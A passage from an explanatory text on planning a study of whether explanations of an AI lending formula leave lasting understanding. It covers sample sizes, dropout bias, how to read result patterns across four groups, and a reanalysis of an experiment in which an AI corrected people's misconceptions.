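Here 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. If 30% of people drop out before the delayed test, the researchers need to recruit 98 / 0.7 = 140 per group, or 560 in total. Brysbaert gives a more exact figure of 100 per group, which would require recruiting 143 per group. A test with groups of 63, as in the Social Security experiment, would detect a difference of 0.4 only about 60% of the time.

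Some conclusions need more than 98 people per group. Brysbaert recommends 145 per group for a three-group study that has to establish which groups differ from each other. Showing that two groups differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction takes about 430 people per group. A non-significant result with 98 per group would therefore not show that the explanations had failed.

Dropout can also bias the results. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen in which an AI tried to correct people's misconceptions about psychology. After two months, between 8% and 20% of each group had dropped out. If the people who learned least are the most likely to leave, a group can seem to remember more than it does. Researchers testing durability should therefore compare the earlier scores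 of those who left and those who stayed.

### Reading the results

| Pattern | Explanation group compared with placebo group, immediately | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Better only on ordinary predictions | No better on unusual cases or what-if questions |
| Deep and lasting | Better on unusual cases and the other four abilities | Still better, even without the immediate test |
| Deep but fading | Better on unusual cases and the other four abilities | Own scores fall and most of the advantage disappears |
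| Task knowledge only | Better at saying who would repay, but not at predicting the lender | Same |

If the explanation and placebo groups do equally well, and both do better than the decisions-only group, the benefit probably came from having something extra to read. People who do well on everything except fault-finding may know the formula but see nothing wrong with its use of addresses.

An explanation group's advantage can shrink because the comparison group improves, not only because people forget. In Corbett and Tangen's experiment, people who had discussed their misconception with the AI initially believed it about 37 points less, on a 100-point scale, than people who had chatted about something neutral. Two months later, the gap was about 21 points. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues estimate that roughly 60% of this narrowing came from the neutral group, whose belief in the misconception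 had also declined. To tell whether understanding has faded in the proposed study, the researchers have to check whether the explanation group's own scores have dropped.

The fourth group helps to interpret scores that don't drop. If people who took the immediate test still know the formula after four weeks, but those who skipped it don't, the explanations taught something that lasted only with the practice the test provided. Most users of real systems are never tested, so they don't get that practice.
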